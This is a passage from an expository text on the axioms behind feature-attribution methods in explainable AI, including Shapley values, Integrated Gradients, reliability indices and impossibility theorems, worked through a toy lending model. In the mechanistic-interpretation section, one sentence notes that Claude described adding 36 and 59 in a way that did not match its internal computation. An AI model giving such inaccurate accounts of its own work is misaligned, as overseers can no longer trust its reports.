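Classical measurement theory would want a theorem showing which conditions make a numerical scale possible. The functional comes with no such theorem. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, offer one for a different property, the stability of explanations. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) starts from drift, the average distance between an explanation and the explanations produced after small changes to the input, the data or the model:

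ERI = 1 / (1 + drift)

An explanation that doesn't drift scores 1, and one with an average drift of 3 scores 0.25. Four axioms support the index. Small changes to an input should cause only small changes in its explanation. If two features carry the same information, merging them before or after producing the explanation should give the same result. As the drift caused by successive model updates approaches zero, the reliability score should approach 1. Small shifts in the population should cause only small changes in the average explanation. Sengupta and colleagues argue that none of the axioms follows from the other three, and for each they construct an explanation method meant to break only that axiom. One of these methods adds a fixed amount to the attributions at one stage of training and subtracts it at the next.

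Their theorem concerns any reliability score that satisfies the axioms, varies continuously and never rates a larger drift above a smaller one. It concludes that such a score must have the form

reliability = ψ(S)

where S is some single-number summary of the drifts and ψ is a continuous function that falls as S rises. Sengupta and colleagues recommend the mean as the summary, but they say clearly that the theorem doesn't require it. This leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose one explanation stays the same after nine small changes out of ten and moves by 10 after the other, while a second explanation moves by 0.5 every time. The second is more reliable by mean drift (0.5 against 1), but the first is more reliable by median drift (0 against 0.5). So the theorem doesn't settle even the order of two explanations.

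Sengupta and colleagues' theorem also differs from the theorem for rods, which starts from comparisons without numbers and proves that a scale exists. Their theorem starts with a numerical distance between explanations and a numerical score, and its third axiom already defines reliability as a decreasing function of drift. It therefore assumes much of what it is supposed to establish.

A more basic limitation is that the axioms don't require an explanation to be true. Imagine that the lender sends everyone it refuses the same letter, which blames inquiries regardless of what is in the file. The explanation never changes, so its drift is 0 and its ERI is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1, a perfect score. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and tested a constant explanation. Its stability over time was 1.00, compared with 0.21 for the attribution method gradient × input. But when the features each method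 ranked highest were used to predict the outcome, those chosen by gradient × input accounted for 87% of the variation and those chosen by the constant explanation accounted for none.

Sengupta and colleagues exclude constant explanations from some of their results by adding a condition called local faithfulness, which requires an explanation to change at least in proportion to the change in the model's output. This condition doesn't guarantee truth either. The lender could attribute each applicant's entire total to inquiries, which would give (0, 0, 0, 9.5) for the original applicant. That explanation is false, but it satisfies the condition because it changes by exactly as much as the score does.

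Sengupta and colleagues describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, but their own results cast doubt on whether it is necessary. They prove that if a model's output can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the input, an explanation that meets the local faithfulness condition must jump as well. Lending decisions often work this way. If utilization were a percentage instead of a yes-or-no factor, a tiny increase could take someone over the lender's limit and turn an approval into a refusal. An explanation that stayed almost the same would be more stable than one that changed abruptly, but it would hide what the model did.

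## What do the axioms for feature attribution guarantee?

The axioms behind the stability index allow a letter that gives inquiries as the reason for every refusal. The axioms for feature attribution look stricter. They come mostly from game theory, refer directly to the model's scores, and in their best-known form allow only one attribution for each case. For the toy lender's applicant, that attribution is A = (2, 2, 3, 2.5), so the axioms seem to rule out B. According to *Feature Importance* (2023), most papers that use the resulting method cite its axioms.

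### Shapley's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide a group's earnings among its players when some of them earn more together than separately. He defined a game as a function v that gives the earnings v(S) of every possible group S. To explain a model, researchers treat its features as the players. For the toy lender, v(S) is the score of a file that contains only the adverse factors in S, so v({h, u}) is 4 and v({h}) is 0. The four axioms below use N for the full set of features and φ(i) for the attribution to feature i.

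| Axiom | Formal statement | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (also called efficiency) | The sum of all φ(i) equals v(N) − v(∅) | The entries account for the whole difference between the output and the baseline output |
| Symmetry | If v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S that contains neither, then φ(i) = φ(j) | Interchangeable features get equal entries |
| Null feature | If v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then φ(i) = 0 | A feature that never changes the score gets zero |
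| Linearity | The attribution for a·v + b·w is a times that for v plus b times that for w | If one model is a weighted sum of two others, so is its explanation |

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms for every game. With n features, it is

φ(i) = sum over every S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

If the features arrive in random order, the first bracket is the probability that the members of S arrive before i and all the others arrive after it. The second bracket is the amount i adds when it arrives. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds over all possible orders.

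The toy lender's four factors can arrive in 24 orders. Delinquency always adds 3 points and inquiries always add 2.5. A short history adds 4 points if high utilization is already in the file and nothing if it isn't. Utilization comes before history in half of the orders, so history averages 2 points. Utilization also averages 2 points by the same reasoning, and the result is A.

The lender's formula also shows why no other rule satisfies the axioms. It is the sum of three games, one of which is worth 4 points if history and utilization are both present and nothing otherwise. In that game, delinquency and inquiries are null, so they get zero. History and utilization are interchangeable, so they get equal entries, which must add up to 4, or 2 each. The other two games give 3 points to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries, and linearity lets us add the results. Shapley's general proof works the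 same way, because every game is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games like these.

All four axioms are necessary for this conclusion. If we give up any one of them, other rules satisfy the remaining three.

| Axiom given up | A rule that satisfies the other three | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Remove each factor alone and record the fall | (4, 4, 3, 2.5) |
| Symmetry | Add the factors in one fixed order: h, u, d, q | (0, 4, 3, 2.5) |
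| Linearity | Divide the total equally among all factors that ever matter | (2.375, 2.375, 2.375, 2.375) |
| Null feature | Divide the total equally among all factors, used or not | (2.375, 2.375, 2.375, 2.375) |

The first result is B, so A and B come from methods that differ on only one of Shapley's axioms, completeness. B's method is a semivalue, a type of method that averages what a feature adds to groups of different sizes and can give each size any weight. B's method puts all the weight on the largest group. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains that semivalues are the methods that satisfy linearity, symmetry and the null feature axiom but need not satisfy completeness.

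### Integrated Gradients

Shapley's players are either present or absent, whereas a pixel can have any brightness. The exact calculation also needs the score of every group, and the number of groups doubles with each extra feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a cheaper method for neural networks. They chose to start from axioms because every experimental test they could think of mixed up faults in the attribution method with faults in the model and the effects of strange inputs. They emphasised two further axioms:

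- Sensitivity: if the input x and the baseline x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φ(i) ≠ 0.
- Implementation invariance: if f(x) = g(x) for every x, then the models f and g get the same attributions.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the feature is the only reason the output is 1.

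Methods that pass credit backwards through a network one layer at a time can violate implementation invariance. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1. If the network multiplies the first two features and then multiplies the result by the third, a method called Deep SHAP gives the first two a quarter of the credit each and the third a half. If the network starts with the last two, the first feature gets the half, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

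Integrated Gradients avoids both problems by following a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulating the gradient on the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

To apply this to the toy lender, we must let the factors take fractional values. At a fraction α of the way from the empty file to the applicant's, every factor equals α. The gradient for history is 4u, which equals 4α at that point and averages 2 over the whole line. The gradient for utilization also averages 2, and the other two gradients are constant at 3 and 2.5, so the result is A again.

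Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value don't always agree. When a model outputs the smaller of two features, the features are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan admit that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

Suppose the term 4hu in the toy lender's formula becomes 4h²u. Every possible file gets the same score as before, because h is always 0 or 1. The Shapley value still gives history and utilization 2 points each, but Integrated Gradients now gives history 2.67 and utilization 1.33. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two formulas differ when h is a fraction. But h is never a fraction in a real file, so the difference comes entirely from inputs that cannot occur.

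In general, Integrated Gradients divides credit for a product among its variables in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, find the equal division naive for a term like x¹⁰⁰y. Their criticism is fair for quantities that vary continuously, but the exponent is meaningless for a yes-or-no factor.

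### How the uniqueness claim was repaired

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients is unique. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the null feature axiom. A path method accumulates the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, and each feature's value moves in only one direction along that path. They then claimed that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, also meet the conditions.

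The first step relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. In the economic problem, extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share can be negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which also allows paths along which a feature's value reverses direction.

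For example, one could add utilization and then history to the toy lender's empty file, remove them in the same order, and add them back the same way. Summing each feature's changes gives (8, −4, 3, 2.5), which totals 9.5. This method satisfies all four axioms, but it gives utilization an attribution of −4, even though high utilization never reduces the applicant's score for denial.

Lundstrom and colleagues ruled out such results with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative attribution if moving features from their baseline values towards their actual ones never lowers the output. They proved that the permitted methods are then exactly the path methods and averages of them.

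The second step had a gap too. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that the symmetry condition applies only when the interchangeable features have equal values, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap by also requiring that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the attributions the same. They also proved uniqueness from several other sets of axioms, one of which includes proportionality. This axiom requires the attributions to be in proportion to the features' values if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For example, if the output is the cube of the sum and the two features are 5 and 1, Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, as proportionality requires, while the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46.

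SHAP, the best-known version of the Shapley value for models, has a similar history. The original proof of its uniqueness treated symmetry as redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this with the fixed-order rule. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restored uniqueness by adding a restricted form of symmetry.

The repaired theorems are sound, but their extra conditions need separate justification. Proportionality makes sense for investors who pool their money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems less natural for models. They doubt that any single attribution method is best, and think the axioms that distinguish Integrated Gradients indicate where it is suitable.

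### One theorem, many Shapley values

Shapley's theorem is about games, so applying it to a model requires deciding what score a group of features has on its own. Different ways of removing the other features produce different Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason for choosing a particular version.

The table shows three baselines for the toy lender. The second is an approved customer with high utilization but no other adverse factors, and the last row averages over the first two.

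| Value given to an absent factor | h | u | d | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The approved customer's value | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Either of these, with equal probability | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

Each row adds up to 9.5 and is the unique Shapley value of its own game. The axioms don't determine whether utilization should get 2 points, 1 or none. Sundararajan and Najmi regard the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. For instance, the lender could choose a baseline that matches the applicant on anything she cannot change, such as her age, so that only changeable features receive credit.

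Averaging the model's output over real cases that share the known values avoids unrealistic inputs, but it can give credit to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it used only three of its ten features. The conditional version of the Shapley value still gave the other seven non-zero attributions. They also point out that if none of a patient's values occurs elsewhere in the data, the method gives all ten features the same attribution. Adding a little random noise is enough to cause this.

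*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that a redundant column can also change the other attributions. Suppose that half of the toy lender's files contain a short history and, independently, half contain high utilization. Under the conditional version, the two factors get 1.5 points each. If the explanation also includes an exact copy of the utilization column, history gets 1.67 points, and utilization and its copy get 0.67 each, even though the formula doesn't use the copy. Two auditors could therefore explain the same decision differently because one of them included an unused column.

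Giving the copy credit doesn't violate the null feature axiom. Knowing the copy's value changes the average score, so it isn't a null player in the game, even though changing it would have no effect on the model. Some researchers welcome this result because it can reveal proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race. Others find it paradoxical. The two sides seem to want answers to different questions. Credit for an unused column is useful to an auditor who wants to know what information predicts the decision, but it misleads somebody who wants to know what the model does with its input.

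### What happens when the axioms become tests

The axioms are conditions on a method, meaning a rule that produces an attribution for any model and input. They define which methods are acceptable but don't measure how good a particular explanation is. Shapley's uniqueness result also differs from the one for length, because his axioms start from requirements for dividing a total rather than from observed comparisons.

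We could still try to turn the axioms into tests of individual explanations. The simplest is the completeness gap:

completeness gap = |sum of the attributions − (f(x) − f(x′))|

A lower value is better. For four attributions, the table compares this value with how well the attribution predicts the effect of removing history from the applicant's file. Removing history lowers her score by 4 points.

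| Attribution | Sum | Completeness gap | Predicted fall without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | 9.5 | 0 | 2 |
| B = (4, 4, 3, 2.5) | 13.5 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 9.5) | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (100, −96, 3, 2.5) | 9.5 | 0 | 100 |

Any attribution that adds up to 9.5 passes, however wrong it is, and any other fails. A therefore passes and B fails, although B is the only one of the four that predicts this fall correctly. The gap is the same test as infidelity with all the factors removed at once, except that infidelity squares the error.

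The other axioms don't help much. The applicant's file contains no null factors, and symmetry requires only that history and utilization get equal entries. Sensitivity applies only when the input differs from the baseline in one feature, while linearity and implementation invariance compare explanations of different models. Any attribution of the form (a, a, b, c) that totals 9.5 therefore passes every test that applies to this case. That includes (0, 0, 0, 9.5), which assigns the whole total to inquiries. Shapley's theorem excludes it only on the basis of what the same method would do with other models.

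An attribution may be of little use even when completeness determines it. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one feature and the output 2 − (x − 1)². Its average output over the population is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so completeness requires an attribution of 2. She might take the positive number to mean that raising x would help, but her output is already at its maximum.

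The completeness gap is more useful for finding mistakes in a calculation. Software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. With one point, at the applicant's own file, the toy calculation gives B. With 20 evenly spaced points ending at her file, history and utilization get 2.1 each and the gap shrinks from 4 to 0.2. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call completeness a "sanity check". They consider it clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, rather than only to pick the most likely label.

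### Are linearity and symmetry desirable?

Linearity is the most disputed of Shapley's axioms. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" but harder to justify than it looks, since the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to language models, says that linearity plays no practical role in its method because it never combines games. But without linearity, the other three axioms would also permit dividing the applicant's 9.5 points equally, so linearity helps determine the answer even for a single model.

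One reply is that many models are sums. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of many decision trees, so it seems reasonable to explain the forest by averaging the trees' explanations. Kumar and colleagues accept part of this argument. They show that, without linearity, an attribution could give equal credit to every feature that matters in a linear model, regardless of the size of its effect.

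The Shapley value can also be derived without linearity. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced linearity and the null feature axiom with a monotonicity condition: if a feature adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another, its attribution in the first game should be at least as large. Monotonicity is easier to defend than linearity as a requirement for explanations, so rejecting linearity is not enough to reject the Shapley value.

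Kumar and colleagues' best example against the Shapley value is a model that multiplies independent features that average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If two features have the values 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets a half. Yet raising the second by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would barely change it. The example is a convincing warning to anyone who wants to know which change would matter most. But symmetry and completeness force the equal division even without linearity, because neither feature contributes anything without the other.

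*Feature Importance* raises a more basic objection: features can interact, so there is no reason to expect their importance to add up. It also questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. For the toy lender, 2 is the average effect of adding a short history over all orders, but few applicants would ask about that average.

Symmetry causes trouble when attributions are used to select features. If two columns contain the same information, a developer usually wants to keep only one. Equal attributions give her no basis for choosing between them, and a strict cut-off would keep both or neither. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), use simple counterexamples to argue that the axioms can work against feature selection. Symmetry may still be right for explaining a single output, where two interchangeable features should be treated equally unless there is a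 reason to distinguish them.

Knowledge of causes could provide such a reason. In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), Frye, Feige and Rowat relax symmetry and average only over orders that put causes before their effects. If the toy lender treats the copied column as an effect of utilization, the copy gets nothing and utilization gets their combined 1.33 points. History stays at 1.67 if the permitted orders count equally, so including the copy still changes the attributions. Kumar and colleagues consider it a serious limitation that the result depends on how much the user knows about the causes.

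### Axioms for other forms of explanation

The axioms for rationales are less decisive. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adapts symmetry, the null feature axiom and a condition related to Young's to methods that select a set of features, and finds that they don't single out one method. For the toy lender, choosing the pair with the highest comprehensiveness can yield Q = {h, d} and choosing the pair with the lowest sufficiency loss yields P = {d, q}, though both procedures satisfy all three conditions.

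*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) considers explanations of a whole class of decisions, such as all refusals. Two of its ten axioms, coreness and exhaustivity, conflict. Coreness restricts an explanation to factors that every refused file contains, whereas exhaustivity requires it to mention every factor that can make a difference. The paper's completeness axiom requires an explanation to include all the core factors and does not concern sums. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that one compatible set of axioms leads to sufficient reasons and another to necessary ones.

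If the toy lender refuses anyone with more than 5 points, a refusal has three minimal sufficient reasons: {d, q}, {h, u, d} and {h, u, q}. No factor appears in all three, so coreness doesn't allow an explanation to mention any factor. If the limit is 6 points, {d, q} is no longer enough, and every refused file contains both a short history and high utilization, so coreness allows an explanation to mention those two.

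These axioms can also expose errors. Coherence, for example, forbids giving reasons for opposite decisions that could both apply to the same file. Methods that work from a sample can violate it. Based on a few files, such a method might give a short history as a reason for refusal and a clean payment record as a reason for approval, even though some applicants have both. Amgoud and Ben-Naim find this fault in a family of methods modelled on LIME and in a similar method called Anchors. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) identifies sample-based methods that satisfy two key axioms and still provide reasons that are sufficient in a weaker sense.

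*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) matches five sets of axioms to five types of counterfactual explanation, some about a single case and some about the system as a whole. As with sufficient and necessary reasons, the theorems help users choose a type of explanation but not judge which of two explanations of that type is better.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that do measure how well a particular explanation fits a particular model. A mechanistic interpretation describes the algorithm inside a neural network as a series of steps that people can understand. Palumbo and colleagues divide the network into the same number of steps and translate its internal activity into the symbols that the description uses, and back again. They then require four things to hold on all but a fraction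 ε of inputs:

1. The description, run from the start, matches the network's internal state after every step.
2. Each step of the description gives the right result when it starts from the network's actual state.
3. Replacing the first part of the network with the corresponding part of the description, up to any step, doesn't change the output.
4. Replacing any single step of the network doesn't change the output either.

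A program can estimate ε for each axiom by counting failures on test inputs. A lower error rate means a closer match to the axiom. The program also has to test the steps together because small errors can accumulate. Ten steps that each fail on 1% of inputs could together fail on 10%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small network that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true. They found that its early layers read the clauses and its later layers in effect try different combinations of true and false for the variables. In their tests, this description satisfied the axioms with measured error rates.

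This approach deliberately gives up implementation invariance. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 fitted its answer but not its internal computation. If one network added the way Claude described and another the way Claude actually did, and both gave the same answer to every sum, an attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance would have to give them the same attributions. The first two of Palumbo and colleagues' axioms are meant to detect the difference. The error rates still depend on how the researcher divides the network and translates its activity, and one description could do better than another on some axioms and worse on others. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they leave it to human judgment whether people can understand the description.

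## When do the attribution axioms fail or conflict?

Attribution A satisfies all of Shapley's axioms, yet it is wrong about the effect of removing the applicant's short history. Several theorems show that such failures extend beyond one formula. Some apply to methods that satisfy particular axioms, and others to almost any list of feature importances. Each theorem depends on assumptions that people tend to omit when they cite it.

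### One attribution for opposite behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees an attribution and wants to know how the model's output changes near one particular case. Suppose an applicant to a lender has a utilization of 50% and wants to know whether reducing it slightly would lower her score for denial. The table shows three models the lender might use. Each is linear between the listed points, and the baseline is 0%.

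| Utilization | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 50% (the applicant) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Attribution to utilization | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Utilization is the only feature here, so completeness requires its attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline score. Its attribution is 5 under both model 1 and model 2, although a small reduction in utilization would help her under model 1 and hurt her under model 2. Models 1 and 3 are identical between 40% and 60% utilization, but their attributions are 5 and 0. Adding separate terms for other factors wouldn't fix this, because linearity would leave utilization's attribution unchanged.

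The general proof uses the same method. It keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes the model farther away to give the attribution any chosen value. The proof requires features that vary over a range, some baseline values outside the neighbourhood of the case, and a class of models flexible enough to combine the local behaviour with a simple continuation elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but the proof doesn't cover the toy lender because its yes-or-no factors don't vary over a range.

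Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. The user has two behaviours in mind, such as "rising" and "falling", and some rule that turns the attribution into an answer, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right about any rising model, and sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right about any falling one. For every complete and linear method,

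specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 and always answering "rising" scores 1 + 0, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does. The result covers the common tasks of recourse, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature, and checking whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on survival, but Model 3 shows why this conclusion doesn't follow.

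This theorem shows that an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity doesn't necessarily tell you how the model behaves near the input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) mistakenly describes it as a proof that the two axioms "cannot coexist", but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

It is also a worst-case result, so a rule might still work well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets (five tabular, three image). They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because each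 test changed a single pixel and people usually read a heatmap by region.

Even in very simple models, an attribution can have the opposite sign to the slope. This happens at x = 1 for about 30% of curves of the form ax² − x, when a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6.

The most direct solution is to run the model. A single run would show the applicant her score at 45%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will reliably detect whether a model responds to a feature, if its output can't change too abruptly. For a watermark covering ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of more than 1% at least nine times out of ten, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together.

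Another solution is to choose a baseline that matches the question. With a baseline of 40%, the attributions for the three models are 1, −1 and 1, which correctly describe what a reduction to 40% would do. Completeness helps here because it makes the attributions add up to the difference the applicant asked about.

### No attribution suits every neighbourhood

Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju reached a related conclusion in 2022 by treating an attribution as a simple approximation to the model in some neighbourhood. As Bilodeau and colleagues summarise it, every method based on altering the input has some neighbourhood where its attribution doesn't match the model. This is because a simple function can't match a complicated one everywhere.

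For example, the curve x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1 but rises by only 1 between 0 and 1, so no single number gives both the slope and the rise. The toy lender has the same problem, since B perfectly predicts single removals and A perfectly predicts the removal of everything. The problem wouldn't arise with a linear model, and a user who knows which neighbourhood matters could avoid it by picking a method to suit. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows a worse problem for complete and linear methods, which can fail even right around the case that the attribution is supposed to explain.

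Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven, also in 2022, studied cases where the direction of the change that would help a person switches. For example, a lender might fund small personal loans and large business loans but refuse requests between £40,000 and £60,000. Somebody who asks for £49,000 should ask for less, and somebody who asks for £51,000 should ask for more. An attribution that changes continuously from one applicant to the next must pass through zero between them, where it indicates neither direction. If it jumped instead, two nearly identical applicants would get very different explanations.

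### Completeness against local consistency

Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that no attribution method can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness for piecewise-linear models in general. Weak dependence requires all inputs in a region to get the same attribution, since the same formula applies to them. The plain gradient has this property. Their definition of completeness is broader than Shapley's because the attributions don't have to add up to a particular value. It only requires that the output, or its difference from the baseline output, can be calculated from the attributions and the inputs.

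The proof counts numbers. With D features, a linear formula has D weights and a constant, making D + 1 numbers, but an attribution has only D. Two different formulas must therefore share an attribution, and nobody can tell from it which output is correct. (Strictly speaking, this assumes that the attribution varies continuously with the formula. Otherwise a method could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, though no practical method does this.)

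Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a model that outputs x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) for the input (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) for (2, 2) and (10, 6) for (4, 4). So x₂ scores higher for the first input, the features tie for the second, and x₁ scores higher for the third. Yet the model computes 3x₁ + x₂ for all three inputs, so x₁ always has three times the weight of x₂. The scores don't reflect this because the path from the baseline first crosses the region where x₂ has the larger weight, and Integrated Gradients includes the gradients from that region in the total.

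The attributions correctly describe how the output rose from zero, but they are misleading about what a small change would do now. The proposition rules out any list of numbers that would describe both correctly for every piecewise-linear model.

The constant causes no trouble if the baseline and the input lie in the same region, where it cancels out, or if the network's neurons have no bias terms, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. For other networks, Srinivas and Fleuret propose giving attributions to the bias terms as well, which satisfies both requirements. In the earlier example of an output that rises to 1 and then stays flat, the formula is 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2, their method gives the feature an attribution of 0 and assigns the whole output of 1 to the first constant in the formula.

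That is accurate, but few people would find it helpful, and a large network contains many such constants. For image classifiers, Srinivas and Fleuret combine everything into one heatmap called FullGrad. They acknowledge that this heatmap can't satisfy both requirements, because it is again a list of one number per pixel.

### Credit for features that a decision didn't need

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compared Shapley values with minimal sufficient reasons, the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee a decision. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to none of these sets. In their main example, a model with four yes-or-no features outputs 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. The values of x₂, x₃ and x₄ guarantee that result whatever x₁ is, so x₁ is irrelevant.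 Yet if absent features take every combination of values equally often, x₁ has the largest Shapley value in absolute size, at 0.17, while the other three features get −0.12 each.

This happens because the Shapley value also counts cases where the other features are still unknown. When no features are known, the average output is 3/16, and learning that x₁ is 0 doubles it to 3/8. The Shapley value therefore credits x₁ for outcomes that the rest of the file rules out. This doesn't violate the null feature axiom, because x₁ does change the average output when added to some groups of features.

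A milder version of this problem occurs with the toy lender. Suppose it refuses anyone with more than 5 points, and an applicant has ordinary utilization but the other three adverse factors. Her delinquency and inquiries together guarantee the refusal. With the same averaging, the Shapley values for the decision are 0.34 for each of those two factors, 0.05 for her short history and −0.11 for her utilization. A baseline of zero would make the last two values zero. But using a single baseline doesn't always solve the problem. In Marques-Silva and Huang's example, a baseline of all ones gives the irrelevant feature 0.25 and the others −0.08 each.

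Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero Shapley value in models with any number of features from three up, and the largest value in models with any number from four up. In the simpler construction, one feature switches between a strict approval rule and a looser one, and both rules reject the case being explained. The switch can't change that decision, but it gets credit because it can change the decision in other cases.

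How often this happens depends on whether one counts functions or inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. But each function has sixteen inputs, and the problem affected only about 10% of all inputs. An irrelevant feature came first for fewer than 0.2% of inputs. Trained models are not a random sample of functions, so these percentages don't show how often practitioners would encounter the problem. However, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports such reversals on several datasets, though they were milder on one, parity5+5.

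One objection was that the early examples all involved yes-or-no classifiers. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) responded with examples using other kinds of classifier, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended the argument to regression models, which output a number instead of a class.

The examples show that a high Shapley value for a feature is not evidence that the decision depended on it. But the critics' conclusion that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed" is too strong, because people who ask about importance may want to know more than what guaranteed the decision. An applicant might also want to know that her short history will count against her if her utilization rises, and the small positive Shapley value for history reflects that possibility.

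The same critics, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, later argued in *The Explanation Game* (2025) that the flaws are no reason to abandon Shapley values, and proposed a new definition of the scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) also keeps the Shapley value at its core. This is possible because Shapley's theorem applies to any game. For instance, we could give a group of features a score of 1 if its values guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature would then be null, so the axioms would give it zero, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ would get a third each. However, the resulting Shapley values would no longer describe how far the output moves.

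### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker and colleagues' own theorem doesn't use Shapley's axioms at all. It concerns a common practice in which developers average the sizes of the attributions over many cases and rank the features by the result. They ask for three things:

- Faithfulness: if a model's attributions put one feature above another, so does the ranking.
- Stability: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
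- Decisiveness: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. (They call this "complete", but it has nothing to do with sums.)

Suppose that delinquency and inquiries nearly always occur together in a lender's records. One training run might produce a model with the terms 3d + 2.5q and another a model with 2.5d + 3q, and the two would be about equally accurate. The impossibility follows in four steps:

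1. One model gives delinquency the larger attribution, and the other gives it to inquiries.
2. A decisive ranking must put one of them first, say delinquency.
3. A stable ranking must then put delinquency first for both models.
4. Faithfulness to the other model requires inquiries to come first, which is a contradiction.

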